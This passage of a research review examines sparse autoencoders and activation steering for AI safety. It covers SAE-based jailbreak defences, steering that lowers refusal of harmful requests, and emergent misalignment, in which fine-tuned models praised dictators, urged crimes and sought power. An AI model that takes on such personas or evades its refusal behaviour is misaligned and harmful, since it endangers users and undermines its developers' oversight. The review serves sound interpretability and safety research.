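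The penalty may be less suitable for separating harmful features from benign ones. It treats latents with similar directions as redundant, but a harmful and a benign feature may have similar directions and still be distinct. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress such features. In the worked example, where the cosine was 0.6, the penalty would push the SAE to change two latents that were already correct.

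They also report better results on two tests of targeted editing, but an audit that Shi and colleagues describe advises against using either test. On one of them, 11 of 35 trained dictionaries ranked above a reference dictionary whose directions and values were exactly correct, though only for a quarter of the features. Lower absorption makes a dictionary more consistent, but there is little evidence so far that it makes safety edits more precise.

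### Does a split in the dictionary reflect a split in the model?

A large SAE may split a single feature into two latents because doing so improves its training score. For example, if it has one latent for chemistry in texts about weapons and another for chemistry in texts about cleaning, that doesn't show that the model keeps harmful and harmless uses of chemistry apart.

Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues that shows how this can happen. The data came from two round clusters in a 100-dimensional space, so there were only two features to find. Over a wide range of penalty strengths, a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a better combined score for reconstruction and sparsity than the best dictionary with two. Makelov and colleagues also found a simple two-valued property in GPT-2 small that was spread over at least ten latents, each active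 on a small set of prompts with no obvious common meaning. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that the model uses these pieces for different purposes.

There is also no standard dictionary size at which latents correspond to basic units. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 latent directions of an SAE for GPT-2. With about four active components per direction, the second SAE explained 55% of the variance in those directions, which suggests that many latents are combinations of simpler ones. But smaller dictionaries miss some features. When the team took latents from a larger SAE that had no close match in a smaller one and added them to the smaller one, its reconstruction error fell by about 10%. A larger dictionary can therefore add missing features and recombine existing ones at the same time. The random starting point of training also affects which latents an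 SAE finds.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may be unable to make some distinctions, however many latents it has. In an SAE with ReLU latents, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. If a harmless request lies on the straight line between two harmful ones, any latent active on both harmful requests is also active on the harmless one. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, used this geometry to prove when a set of latents that must all be active together can pick out a concept exactly. Adding latents does not help when examples from outside the concept lie between examples of it. The researchers note that this is a particular problem when separating a narrow concept from the rest of a broader one, such as weapons chemistry from the rest of chemistry.

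Separate groups of latents could still cover the harmful requests together, but no single group would represent harm in general. Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on artificial data, photographs and customer reviews, so it is still unclear how often harmful and harmless requests are arranged this way.

### How well random directions score

Researchers usually judge SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations and by tests of whether their latents are meaningful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that an SAE can do well on several of these tests without learning much about the model's features.

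One experiment tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some common and others rare. It compared four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents and the correct average number of active latents. All four explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. If the same is true of language models, SAEs are especially likely to miss features for rare kinds of harmful content.

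For a real model, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. One kept its decoder directions fixed at random values, and another did the same with its encoder. The third could adjust its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on three tests:

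| Test | Fully trained | Random or near-random |
|---|---|---|
| Another language model can predict from a description when a latent is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| A single latent identifies a concept, such as the sentiment of a text | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing latents changes one fact and preserves others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, so some will match almost any concept by chance. A latent can therefore have a convincing description such as "dangerous chemicals" even in an SAE whose directions have barely changed from random ones.

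However, the near-random version still learned a good deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of about 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point. When the decoder directions were completely fixed, the score for editing facts fell to about 0.6, and the variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Even then, the encoder could learn when to use each random direction.

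Shi and colleagues add that the editing comparison is informative at only one of the three sites tested, because both trained and restricted SAEs scored near 0.5 at the other two. In a separate experiment on how GPT-2 small identifies the right name in a sentence, trained SAEs gave much better control than an SAE with a fixed random decoder. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as proof that SAEs fail. For safety work, a good description or a high general score is therefore weak evidence that a latent isolates harm.

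### Are sparse edits more precise?

A more direct test is whether editing latents changes a behaviour with fewer side effects than editing an ordinary direction. Luo, Liang and Xuan (July 2026) compared the two kinds of edit on refusal in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* The sparse edit switched off many latents whose directions resembled the refusal direction, and the dense edit steered with the refusal direction itself. They measured how often each edit led to a harmful reply, to gauge how directly it acted on refusal.

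Such comparisons can easily mislead, so Luo and colleagues matched the two edits in several respects:

| What they matched or checked | Misleading result this prevents |
|---|---|
| Total size of the change to the activations | An edit seems precise because it is weak |
| Layer | The dense edit seems inefficient because it spreads the same total change over many layers |
| Subspace | The dense edit differs because it uses directions that the chosen latents cannot express |
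| Coherence of the reply | A classifier counts garbled text as harmful, so a damaging edit seems effective |

To match the subspace, they kept only the part of the refusal direction that could be written as a weighted sum of the chosen latents' directions. Any remaining difference then had to come from how the edits used that subspace.

On Gemma-2-9B, whether the sparse edit changed refusal more than the dense edit depended on where the dense edit acted. When the dense edit acted on all layers, the sparse edit changed refusal more for the same total disturbance, and at low and moderate strengths it did not measurably lower MMLU or GSM8K scores. This is weak evidence that the latents isolated refusal, because a dense edit at the same layer had more effect than the sparse edit at every strength, by up to 29 percentage points. The dense edit also had more effect when restricted to the same subspace,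 although the difference at the lowest strength was too small to be clear. At the highest strength, the sparse edit also did more damage to the model's other abilities.

The sparse edit had a large advantage on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B, but Luo and colleagues compared it only with the all-layer baseline on those models. The same-layer test could reverse those results too. On Llama, the dense edit hardly affected refusal at any strength, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the model's geometry. However, Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal with a single direction in all 13 models they tested, so the cause may instead be a weak baseline.

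The coherence check mattered most in Gemma-2-2B. After one sparse edit, a safety classifier judged 48% of the replies to be harmful and coherent, but a second classifier, which checked whether the reply carried out the request, put the figure at about 1%. The sparse edits also lowered GSM8K accuracy by 44 to 50 points compared with dense edits of similar size. Because the sparse edits did so much damage, they provide little evidence about where the model represents refusal.

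Switching off latents unrelated to the target behaviour can still damage a model's other abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, removing a large random set of latents barely changed refusal but lowered GSM8K accuracy from 70% to 38%. MMLU fell by only about one point, so a researcher who checked only MMLU would have missed the damage.

Luo and colleagues also tried to strengthen refusal, which is closer to what a developer would want. With the prompts they used, the unedited Gemma-2-9B complied with about 91% of harmful requests. Reducing compliance to 30% lowered the GSM8K score by 3 points when they added the refusal direction and by 19 points when they amplified refusal latents. They conclude that sparse edits suit removing a behaviour and dense edits suit adding one. The claim about adding a behaviour fits their data and the damage that O'Brien and colleagues found when they amplified a refusal latent.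 The claim about removing one relies on the all-layer comparison, which their same-layer test on Gemma-2-9B contradicts.

### Using latents against jailbreaks

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues are more favourable to SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (February 2026). They used latents to defend models against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to obtain harmful answers that a model would normally refuse. They argue that earlier attempts often failed because researchers chose the wrong latents or too few of them.

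Their method compares the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak wrapped around it. It uses only the tokens of the request itself, so the wrapper's words do not directly enter the comparison. It discards latents that change in more than 95% of the pairs, since these probably reflect the general format of the prompts, and then uses statistical tests to select latents that shift consistently in one direction. It steers the selected latents, often tens or hundreds at once, back towards their values without the jailbreak.

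Assogba and colleagues compared this with steering along a difference-of-means vector at the same layer, so the comparison avoids the mismatch that Luo and colleagues identified. They chose the safest setting for each method that cost no more than 10 points on MMLU, fluency or IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. The safety scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better:

| Model | No defence | Selected latents | Dense vector |
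|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 |

The selected latents did clearly better on Llama and Qwen, but the two methods almost tied on Gemma-2-9B, the model on which Luo and colleagues found that the sparse advantage disappeared. Instruction-following dropped the most, by 7 to 9 points, while MMLU fell by less than 3. Compliance with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones declined more slowly than instruction-following as the defence grew stronger.

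The defence also worked on kinds of jailbreak that Assogba and colleagues had not used to select the latents. Against an attack that adapts to the model's replies, it outperformed the dense vector on all four models, but its safety scores were only 25 to 36 under the same limit on side effects. Simpler defences were sometimes competitive. On Llama, a written reminder to behave responsibly raised the safety score to 77.3 with almost no side effects, more than the latents achieved within the limit.

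There is good evidence that the way latents are selected matters. On Llama, comparing whole prompts instead of matching tokens worsened the trade-off between safety and usefulness, and so did ranking latents by the size of their change without the statistical tests. Dropping both token matching and the tests made the model safe but nearly useless. The quality of the SAE seemed to matter little. Across 13 SAEs for the same layer, neither sparsity nor reconstruction accuracy reliably predicted how well the defence worked.

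This may explain part of the contrast with O'Brien and colleagues, who steered with one or two latents chosen from those active during a refusal. A latent can be active during a refusal because of the topic or the wording. Comparing the same request in two settings removes many of these accidental differences, so the method may succeed mainly by keeping them out of the estimate. But computing the dense vector from matched tokens made it ineffective. The sparse dictionary therefore seems to contribute something, perhaps by letting the researchers filter out individual parts of the difference.

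Some of the selected latents appear unrelated to harm. Among the top 25 for Llama, the highest-ranked one concerned freedom of speech and assembly, and others had labels about music artists, healthy drinks and Java programming. Four had no recorded examples from which to write a label. All 25 became less active when the jailbreak was present, so they are useful for detecting and reversing its effect even if they don't represent harm.

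Assogba and colleagues also show that their edit is equivalent to adding one fixed vector to the activations. The decoder computes a weighted sum of the latents' directions, so shifting the selected latents by fixed amounts always adds the same combination of those directions. Once this vector has been computed, the SAE is no longer needed. The main advantage of an ideal SAE is that it would leave an activation unchanged when the harmful feature is absent. The method loses this advantage because it adds the vector to harmless requests too, which may be why instruction-following suffers.

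## Can misaligned personas be separated from ordinary traits?

Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller and more specific dataset, can change much more than the behaviour shown in the training examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. As Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about topics unrelated to code. They gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. This effect, called *emergent misalignment*, largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone did not cause it.

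A popular explanation is that the model learned many *personas*, or consistent characters, from its original training text. Bad answers are more likely to come from a reckless or malicious character, so training on them strengthens that character, which then also appears in other conversations.

If one direction carried this change, a developer could detect and correct the misbehaviour in every subject without anticipating each kind. But models also use unpleasant characters for harmless purposes, such as writing a villain's dialogue. If those uses depend on the same direction, removing it would make the model worse at them too.

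### A toxic persona and its harmless neighbours

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it on incorrect answers in one subject at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance, and each dataset made it broadly misaligned. They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents to compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 latents whose activity increased most and selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly when used for steering.

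The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activity also distinguished every misaligned model from the aligned ones. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although behavioural tests detected no misalignment at that level.

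Most of the other nine latents concern kinds of writing that are usually harmless, including satire, understatement, fiction and scathing reviews. A satirist and a malicious adviser may recommend the same reckless scheme, so a model might plausibly represent them in similar ways. Suppressing these latents might therefore make the model worse at satire. The steering tests measured misalignment and incoherence, so they would not reveal such a loss.

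The ten latents had different effects. Steering with the toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas a latent for sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors. The latents' directions were more similar to each other than those of random latents, but not identical. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched any single latent.

In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), Dupré la Tour examined latents that became less active after the same fine-tuning. Many of these concerned explanations, advice and answers to questions. The latent whose activity fell most is normally very active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Steering towards it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. These latents seem to protect against misalignment, but steering the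 original model away from many of them did little to misalign it.

A developer could therefore restore the helpful persona instead of suppressing the toxic one, but this might have a different drawback. Strengthening the assistant latent everywhere could make a model's creative writing duller. Another model compared the steered answers and described those steered towards the latent as clear, neutral and practical, and those steered away from it as creative, abstract and whimsical.

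### Steering after training and during training

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, introduced *persona vectors* for traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination (stating invented information as fact). A persona vector is the difference between a model's mean activations on responses that show a trait and on responses that do not. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the method can extract a vector automatically from a written description of the trait.

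Developers can subtract a persona vector while the finished model runs, or use *preventative steering*, which adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Adding the vector can keep the model from learning the unwanted trait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's activation along the hallucination vector is 1 and that fitting the training data requires 5. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the activation reaches 5. If developers add 4 during training, the model can fit the data without that change, and its activation returns to 1 when they remove the vector.

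Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared the costs of the two methods. They taught the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. This raised its accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made it hallucinate more. They then chose the steering strength at which each method brought hallucination back to its original level:

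| Method | Accuracy on the new facts | Effect on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without steering | 93% | – |
| Steering after training | 37% | Substantial loss |
| Steering during training | 79% | Almost none |

Steering after training reduced accuracy on the new facts by 56 percentage points, compared with 14 for steering during training. Some of this loss probably reflects a component shared by newly learned facts and invented ones. As Chen and Arditi point out, both require the model to state something that its original training did not support. MMLU accuracy also fell when they steered after training, so general disruption probably contributed to the loss too.

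The preserved MMLU score does not mean that preventative steering has no other side effects. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that encourage hallucination, and measured how often HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, obtained harmful answers from them. The trait scores, out of 100, measure how strongly the models still hallucinated:

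| Model | Harmful answers without steering | Harmful answers with the strongest steering | Hallucination score with the strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0 |

Steering against hallucination thus affected compliance with harmful requests more than it did hallucination. This side effect was desirable, and steering may have produced much of it by preventing damage from the training data. Without steering, Llama gave harmful answers to 61% of the requests after training on the hallucination data, but only 8% after training on data that encourage sycophancy. The hallucination data may have taught the models to answer when they should decline, whether because they did not know the answer or because the request was harmful.

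Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with the unsafe prompts in XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some of these small changes could be noise. The large drops after hallucination steering are less likely to be noise because they occurred in all three models.

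### One shared direction or several?

Researchers have found persona latents in open models too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They ranked latents by how much their activity changed compared with fine-tuning on good advice, and used written descriptions of the latents to choose about 30 candidates per model.

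Steering with 25 of the 126 candidate latents (20%) induced misalignment in models trained on good advice. The researchers had chosen candidates that looked relevant, so this rate does not apply to latents in general. Random latents from the same pool of strongly changed ones almost never induced misalignment, so general damage from steering cannot explain the result.

In Gemma 2 9B, the three strongest latents produced different kinds of misalignment in response to the same prompt. One made the model say it wanted everyone to worship it, another made it prescribe how men and women should behave, and the third produced rhetoric about mobilising the masses. Most of the latents that induced misalignment involved the pursuit of power and control, but they differed in the kind of behaviour they produced as well as its strength.

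The latents that caused the most misalignment were not always the best ones to suppress. Steering against the strongest latent in Gemma 2 did not reliably correct the models fine-tuned on bad advice, but steering against its megalomania latent reduced misalignment to around 1% in all three subjects. A latent may be able to cause misbehaviour without causing it in a particular model. Vetter and colleagues also reduced misalignment using latents for ordinary, desirable traits. For example, strengthening a latent for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced misalignment in the medical version of Gemma 2 from 27.5% to 1.25%.

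These results count against a single direction, but *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou et al., 2026) reports that one vector can have very broad effects. The researchers subtracted a model's average activations from those of a version fine-tuned on insecure code, then added the difference to the original model. The steered model gave harmful answers in all 16 categories of request tested, none limited to insecure code. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect.

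A vector that works everywhere can still combine several features. When Cao and colleagues restricted their vector to subspaces of different sizes, misalignment rose quickly over the first few dimensions and levelled off at about ten. Their tests consisted of harmful requests that the original model almost always refused, so part of the effect may have been a loss of refusal, which is narrower than a change of persona.

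Other experiments also suggest that different kinds of bad advice use some of the same model components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. In each version, they identified the five attention heads that contributed most to a direction for misalignment. Three of these heads were common to all three versions. Replacing the output of the five heads with that of the original model reduced misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial version and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical one, without making the answers less coherent. However, the final test used only nine prompts, and all the example answers used to define the directions came from the medical version.

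Nadaf looked for the shared structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model each response twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once with the same speaker described as cautious. Because the response was identical both times, the difference in activations reflected the model's representation of the speaker. For each of four subjects, Nadaf summarised these differences as a four-dimensional subspace.

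On average, a unit vector in one subject's subspace kept 51% of its squared length when projected onto another subject's subspace. Random subspaces would give 0.08%. The shared structure was largely separate from writing style, such as formal or casual wording, though its overlap with style was still about 18%, compared with less than 0.2% expected by chance.

The evidence fits a small set of related directions better than a single direction or many unrelated mechanisms. Suppressing only one direction may leave other forms of misalignment intact, while suppressing the whole set would affect more of the model's ordinary behaviour. In Nadaf's experiment, removing the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning eliminated broad misalignment, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data.

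That narrow behaviour was harmful, but the same loss would matter if a developer wanted the model to learn something useful from imperfect data. There is some evidence that narrow and broad learning can happen at partly different times. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models had learned an average of 93% of an insecure-coding task before broad misalignment appeared.

### Warmth and sycophancy

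Traits can be hard to separate even when one is clearly desirable. For example, an assistant that supports people in distress should be warm without agreeing with everything they say. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the agreeableness of a model's persona correlates with its sycophancy, with coefficients of up to 0.87.

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, tried to make Llama 2 7B Chat warmer and less sycophantic at the same time. The directions for the two traits point in similar ways, so they also tried orthogonalising them, which means changing the coordinates so that an edit to one trait leaves the other's coordinate unchanged. The scores below are percentages, and higher scores mean more of the trait:

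| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, with ordinary vectors | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, with orthogonalised vectors | 51.5 | 42.0 |

Reducing sycophancy alone lowered warmth by 35 points. Adding the ordinary warmth vector recovered only 3.5 of those points, while the orthogonalised version recovered 15.5. A variant that set each trait to a chosen level, instead of pushing it by a fixed amount, did only one point better. All the models with reduced sycophancy remained much colder than the original.

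One reason may be the examples used to find the directions. When Ogasawara and colleagues plotted the activations along the two directions, they found very few in the region for warm but not sycophantic responses. They suspect that many examples show both traits despite being designed to show only one.

Suppose the data contain responses that are warm and sycophantic, cold and sycophantic, or cold and honest, but none that are warm and honest. These three groups are enough to calculate one direction for warmth and another for sycophancy. But combining the two to produce a warm, honest answer assumes that their effects are additive, and we can't test that assumption without warm, honest responses. Orthogonalising the directions changes the calculation but doesn't add those responses to the data.

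Warmth and sycophancy are related in meaning and often occur together, so unlike unrelated features in superposition, they would probably overlap even in a much wider model. Better examples would help separate them if the overlap comes from a contaminated estimate, but not if the model uses a shared component for both, such as a tendency to please the user.

Other overlaps in the same experiments were far too large to result from a shortage of dimensions. In Llama 2, the direction for seeking power had a cosine of 0.87 with the direction for cooperating with other AI systems, and 0.75 with the direction for accepting correction from people. The second overlap is surprising because developers generally want a model to accept correction and not to seek power. All three sets of examples came from the same family of multiple-choice tests, so the directions may partly represent a response to the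 question format, such as a tendency to answer "yes".

### Refusal depends on persona

Persona and refusal directions can affect each other even when they barely overlap. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026), steering Llama-3.1-8B towards a compliant persona reduced its refusal of harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%, although the cosine between the two directions was only −0.18. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the cosine was −0.28, refusal fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

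Many of the answers that replaced refusals were useless. In Llama, 56% of all responses were incoherent or otherwise degenerate, so disruption accounts for part of the drop in refusals. But the persona direction also mattered. When Zhong and Li ablated it at the layer where they had added it, the refusal rate returned to 96.8%, whereas ablating a random direction at a slightly later layer made no difference.

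The return to 96.8% is largely expected, because removing a vector at the layer where it was added mostly undoes the edit. Ablating the persona direction at that later layer is a better test, because the layers in between have already processed it. This still restored refusal to 85.9%, which suggests that the persona signal continued to suppress refusal as it passed through the model.

Zhong and Li argue that the model still computes that it should refuse, but the persona prevents later layers from acting on the result. As evidence, they report that adding the refusal direction in later layers of Llama raised refusal to as much as 65.5%, while adding it in earlier layers hardly helped. They acknowledge that the early edit may have failed for a separate reason, so the mechanism remains uncertain.

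If this account is right, strengthening the refusal direction will not reliably protect a model whose persona has changed, because the stronger signal may have no effect on later layers. A developer who changes the persona to make a model more accommodating may also weaken refusal without changing the refusal direction. The compliant persona in this experiment was close in meaning to a willingness to answer anything, so milder traits may have less effect on refusal. Changes to refusal can also affect other traits, since Siu and colleagues found that edits intended to reduce refusal also changed sycophancy.

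## Can the side effects of steering be predicted and reduced?

Developers usually learn about side effects by applying a steering vector and then testing the model, so they find changes only in the behaviours they thought to test. Predicting side effects beforehand could help them choose what to test. Several teams have also designed edits that should do less damage.

### Forecasting from unsteered text

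Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured side effects before trying to predict them. They listed 67 behaviours, from empathy to fixing bugs with the smallest possible change, and computed difference-of-means directions for them in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered along each direction at five strengths on 96 prompts, and another language model rated every reply for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. They used the slope of the ratings against steering strength as the size of each effect. A *self-effect* is the change in the steered behaviour, and a *cross-effect* is the change in any other behaviour. They kept the 47 to 52 directions per model that had a reliable self-effect.

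Between 33% and 50% of the cross-effects were statistically significant, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect changed a rating by 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Disruption therefore explains little of the side effects, partly because the team avoided steering strengths at which the text degenerated. About 64% of the variance followed a single pattern, in which steering tended to make replies either more elaborate or more terse, and behaviours such as giving examples and volunteering suggestions changed accordingly.

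To forecast these effects, Ong and colleagues used only text from the unsteered model. They trained a linear probe rⱼ to predict the rating of behaviour j from the activation at a later layer. They also fitted a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the one at the steered layer. The forecast for steering along vᵢ is then

predicted effect on behaviour j = (Wvᵢ)·rⱼ

The matrix maps the steering vector through the layers in between, and the dot product measures how far the result extends along the probe's direction. Fitting the matrix and the probe took at most 2,039 replies per model, compared with about 128,000 for the full measurement.

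The size of a side effect depended more on the affected behaviour, which alone explained 34 to 49% of the variance, than on the steered behaviour, which explained 5 to 15%. The best way to find a new vector's largest side effects was therefore to rank behaviours by how much they had changed under other vectors. Of the five behaviours this method ranked highest, 42 to 54% had effects in the largest tenth, compared with 25 to 34% for the forecast. However, the method needs measurements from earlier steering, which a developer may not have.

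The sign of the effect depended on the particular pair of behaviours, and the forecast was more useful for predicting it. Among the tenth of cases where the forecast predicted the largest effects, it gave the right sign 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. For a new steering vector, the predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.35 to 0.39, while measurement noise would have allowed 0.83 to 0.91. A developer could use such a forecast to decide what to test first, but would still need to run the tests. The ratings are also uncertain, since one researcher rated 15 behaviours by hand and reached the team's threshold for agreement on only four.

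### What the cosine between two directions misses

The cosine between two steering directions is a much simpler predictor. It is the same whichever direction the developer steers along, so the side effect it predicts is always the same too.

The side effects between two behaviours are often asymmetric. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, Ong and colleagues found that 18 to 26% had effects of opposite sign. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Overlap at the steered layer cannot produce this by itself, so the later layers must respond differently to the two vectors.

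The cosine explained at most 19% of the variance in cross-effects on behaviours held out from the fit, and the best of several corrected versions explained 23%. The cosine with the refusal direction, an obvious safety check, had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal. This agrees with Korznikov and colleagues' finding that latents can weaken refusal even when they are almost perpendicular to the refusal direction. A low cosine with the refusal direction is therefore poor evidence that a vector is safe.

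The cosine still gives some indication of the effect's sign. In the tenth of cases where it predicted the largest effects, it got the sign right 66 to 75% of the time, which was not clearly different statistically from the more elaborate forecast. Raj similarly found a weak correlation for the direction of change and almost none for its size. The more elaborate forecast can cover more behaviours, including those with no known working steering vector, because it needs only a probe for the affected behaviour.

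### Choosing latents before steering with them

Similarity between directions may be more useful for estimating how widely an edit will spread. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, studied 300 SAE latents in each of four models. Duan added each latent's direction to the activations and measured the edit's *stability* and *collateral spread*. Stability was high if the edit changed the model's next-token scores similarly across texts. Collateral spread was the number of latents in a later layer that changed noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the next-token scores.

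Duan then tried to predict these measures from properties computed before steering, including how similar a latent's direction was to those of its nearest neighbours, how often the latent was active alongside others, and how strongly its direction directly affected the next-token scores. In GPT-2 small, similarity to neighbours was the best single predictor of how many later latents changed (correlation 0.47), which suggests that overlapping directions contributed to the side effects in that model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best single predictor was the direct effect on the next-token scores (0.46). Combining most of the properties raised the correlation to between 0.38 and 0.63, depending on the model.

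Duan used the predictions to sort latents that were not used in the fitting into clean and messy groups, then steered with them on new texts. In GPT-2 small, the latents predicted to be clean were more stable and had less collateral spread than those predicted to be messy. In Pythia-70M, only stability clearly improved. In Llama-3.1-8B, only collateral spread improved, falling by about a quarter, and in Gemma-2-2B it fell by about 4%. Screening can therefore help, but a developer would have to fit and check the predictor separately for each model. Collateral spread counts changes in latents and does not measure losses of ability.

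### Minimising collateral damage

A developer can also look for the least damaging edit that still has the desired effect. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, treat this as an optimisation problem. Let h be the activation before the edit and x the activation after it, both scaled to length one, and let d be the target direction. They fix the reading along the target, d·x, at a chosen value and then minimise

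the average of (f·(x − h))²

over the directions f of all other features. Each term is the squared change in the reading of one feature. Since nobody has a complete list of features, they use the activations of ordinary text in place of f. An edit is then costly if it lies along directions that ordinary text uses heavily.

Plain addition moves the activation only along d, regardless of the effect on other readings. The new method, COAST, can also move it in other directions. The two-dimensional vectors show why this helps, if we ignore the requirement to keep the length fixed. To raise the reading along u = (1, 0) by 1, plain addition adds (1, 0), which also raises the reading along b = (0.6, 0.8) by 0.6. Adding (1, −0.75) instead raises the reading along u by the same amount and leaves the reading along b unchanged. But this vector is 25% longer and could disturb a third feature more, so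 the best edit depends on which features matter most.

COAST mainly addresses packing, but it also keeps the activation's length fixed, which should limit disruption. In tests that changed how often four chat models refused, accuracy on six short benchmarks was up to 20 points higher with COAST than with plain addition for the same steering effect. Most of this advantage seems to come from keeping the length fixed, which an ordinary rotation also does. Nguyen and colleagues tested such a rotation, which turns h towards d until it reaches the required reading, without considering other features. COAST's average accuracy was within about 0.3 points of the rotation's in every model. Its largest gain over the rotation on a single benchmark was 2.3 points, on GSM8K.

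They also prove that ordinary rotation is already the best solution if the other features are spread evenly in all directions, as they might be if packing were arbitrary. The extra calculation helps only when features cluster in some directions. In Qwen2.5-14B, their measure of damage had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on each benchmark. But damage and accuracy both depend on steering strength, so the length of the edit alone might have predicted accuracy nearly as well.

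The method will give too little protection to abilities that ordinary text rarely uses, because their features contribute little to the average. It also measures effects only at the layer it edits, so it can miss damage that arises in later layers. If the target behaviour needs the shared component b, an edit that holds the reading along b constant may fail to produce that behaviour.

### Orthogonalising the steering direction

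If the developer already knows which direction to protect, they can subtract it from the steering direction:

u′ = u − (u·b)b = (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

The result, u′, is perpendicular to b and has length 0.8. Steering along u′ leaves the reading along b unchanged, but each unit of strength raises the reading along u by only 0.64 instead of 1.

Whether this loss matters depends on the reason for the overlap. If the overlap comes from packing, the developer can steer about 1.56 times as strongly to get the same (1, −0.75) as before. If it comes from a contaminated estimate, the subtraction can improve the direction. In the earlier chemistry example, subtracting the chemistry part of the estimated direction (0.8, 0.6) leaves (0.8, 0), which points exactly along harmfulness.

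However, if u and b overlap because they share a real component, the subtraction removes part of the target. A direction for weapons chemistry might then represent little more than hostile intent, and steering more strongly would not restore what was removed. The calculation is the same whatever the reason for the overlap, so the developer can identify the reason only by testing the model's behaviour. Orthogonalisation also does not reduce disruption, and later layers can still turn a perpendicular edit into a side effect.

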